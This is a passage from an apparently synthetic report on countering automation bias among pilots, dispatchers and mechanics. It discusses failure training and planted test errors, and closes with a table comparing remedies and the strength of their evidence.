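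People seem to learn mainly about the kind of failure they have seen. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave another 24 people an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced missed alarms, while others only heard that failures might occur. Those who experienced missed alarms later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and made as many commission errors.

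A simulator session in which the tablet tool fails to flag a closed runway might teach crews to check runways but not traffic. An airline would have to include several kinds of failure in its training and add new ones when a software update changes the tool's weaknesses.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that a failure of the aid affects people's behaviour more than a period of correct advice does. This suggests that including a few failures in training could help. But they also found that some people follow wrong advice after looking at the information that contradicts it, either because they discount it or because they don't take it in. Training that only gets people to look at the right information won't help with these errors.

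Failure training is easy to add for pilots, who already practise regularly in the simulator for engine failures that most of them will never have. A dispatcher or mechanic would need a practice version of the tool with realistic cases. These experiments were too short to show whether the effect lasts through six months of good advice, and they did not measure whether trained users also reject more correct advice.

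### Planting errors in daily work

Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags to keep reminding screeners what they are looking for. If the screener spots the weapon, a message explains that it was a test. If the screener clears the bag, a message shows what they missed. The airport also gets a detection rate for each screener.

Planted images also counteract people's tendency to miss rare targets. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Real weapons are far rarer than that, so a screener who saw no planted images could go years without finding one.

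Something similar could work for dispatch, although there seems to be no published test of it. Suppose an airline has 100 dispatchers who each see 20 suggestions a day, and the software plants an error in one of every 100 suggestions. That makes 20 planted errors a day and 400 in 20 working days, enough to measure a detection rate of 60% to within about five percentage points.

The system would have to remove each planted error as soon as the dispatcher accepted it, before the route reached a crew or another program. The errors would also have to resemble the tool's real ones, not just typing mistakes. Experts often disagree about the best route, so each planted error would have to involve a clear fault, such as a closed runway. The measured detection rate would therefore not cover subtler mistakes.

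Planted errors could also make people too suspicious. Suppose a tool is wrong in 0.5% of its suggestions, and planted errors raise the apparent rate to 1.5%. If the checker from the earlier examples, whose sensitivity is 1.9, adjusts perfectly to the apparent rate, they will catch 34% of the errors instead of 16%, but will reject 1.1% of good suggestions instead of 0.2%. In 10,000 real suggestions, that is nine more catches and about 86 more false overrides, 17 of which end badly if q is 0.2. The trade is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least twice as bad as a false override that ends badly. Missing a route with too little fuel is easily that bad, but missing one that adds a few minutes to the flight is not.

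In maintenance, the tool could show a deliberately wrong diagnosis when the mechanic opens the case and withdraw it before anyone orders a part or signs for the work. Bainbridge's objection still applies, since people may stop trusting a tool that is set up to give wrong answers. Telling staff that the airline plants errors, and revealing each one immediately, should help them distinguish the tests from the tool's real performance. Planting errors in flight would be much harder to justify, because a crew with a hydraulic failure should not have to wonder whether a recommendation is a test. Pilots should therefore be tested this way in the simulator.

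### The remedies compared

Few of the experiments measured false overrides, so an airline can't tell from most of them whether the better checking is worth its cost.

| Remedy | Measured effect on missed errors | Effect on false overrides | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status display instead of a command | Less harm when the aid was wrong, but still worse than no aid | Not reported | Pilot has to work out the response | Fair: one simulator experiment with 27 pilots |
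| Changing confidence | Fewer stalls, and more reversals of wrong responses | Not reported | Needs well-calibrated confidence | Fair: one simulator experiment with 30 pilots, but mixed results elsewhere |
| Explanations | Less overreliance on hard tasks if the explanation exposes the error | No separate figure | Time to read them, and a risk of false reassurance | Good for mazes, weak for aviation: 731 online participants |
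| Cognitive forcing | Wrong advice followed 48% of the time instead of 64% | Possibly a small rise | Time, complexity and lower acceptance | Fair for lay people: 199 online workers |
| Evidence for and against each option | Wrong advice followed 53% of the time instead of 74% in one experiment; no gain in accuracy in two others | Right advice rejected 24% of the time instead of 18% in one experiment | Up to 20 seconds more per decision | Mixed: 967 lay people in three experiments |
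| Second person | None found | Not reported | Another person's time | Weak for trained crews: 144 students |
| "Verify" reminder | None found | Not reported | Very low | Weak: the same 144 students |
| Teaching about automation bias | Wrong instructions followed 43% of the time instead of 64%; no change in omission errors | Not reported | A short briefing | Weak to fair: the same 144 students |
| Failures during training | More checking, and fewer omission errors after experiencing missed alarms | Not reported | Practice time and realistic cases | Weak for aviation: two laboratory experiments with 24 people each |
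| Planted errors | Not measured for decision support; people miss fewer targets when targets are common | Probably a rise | Safeguards, and possibly some loss of trust | Established practice in baggage screening, untested in dispatch and maintenance |
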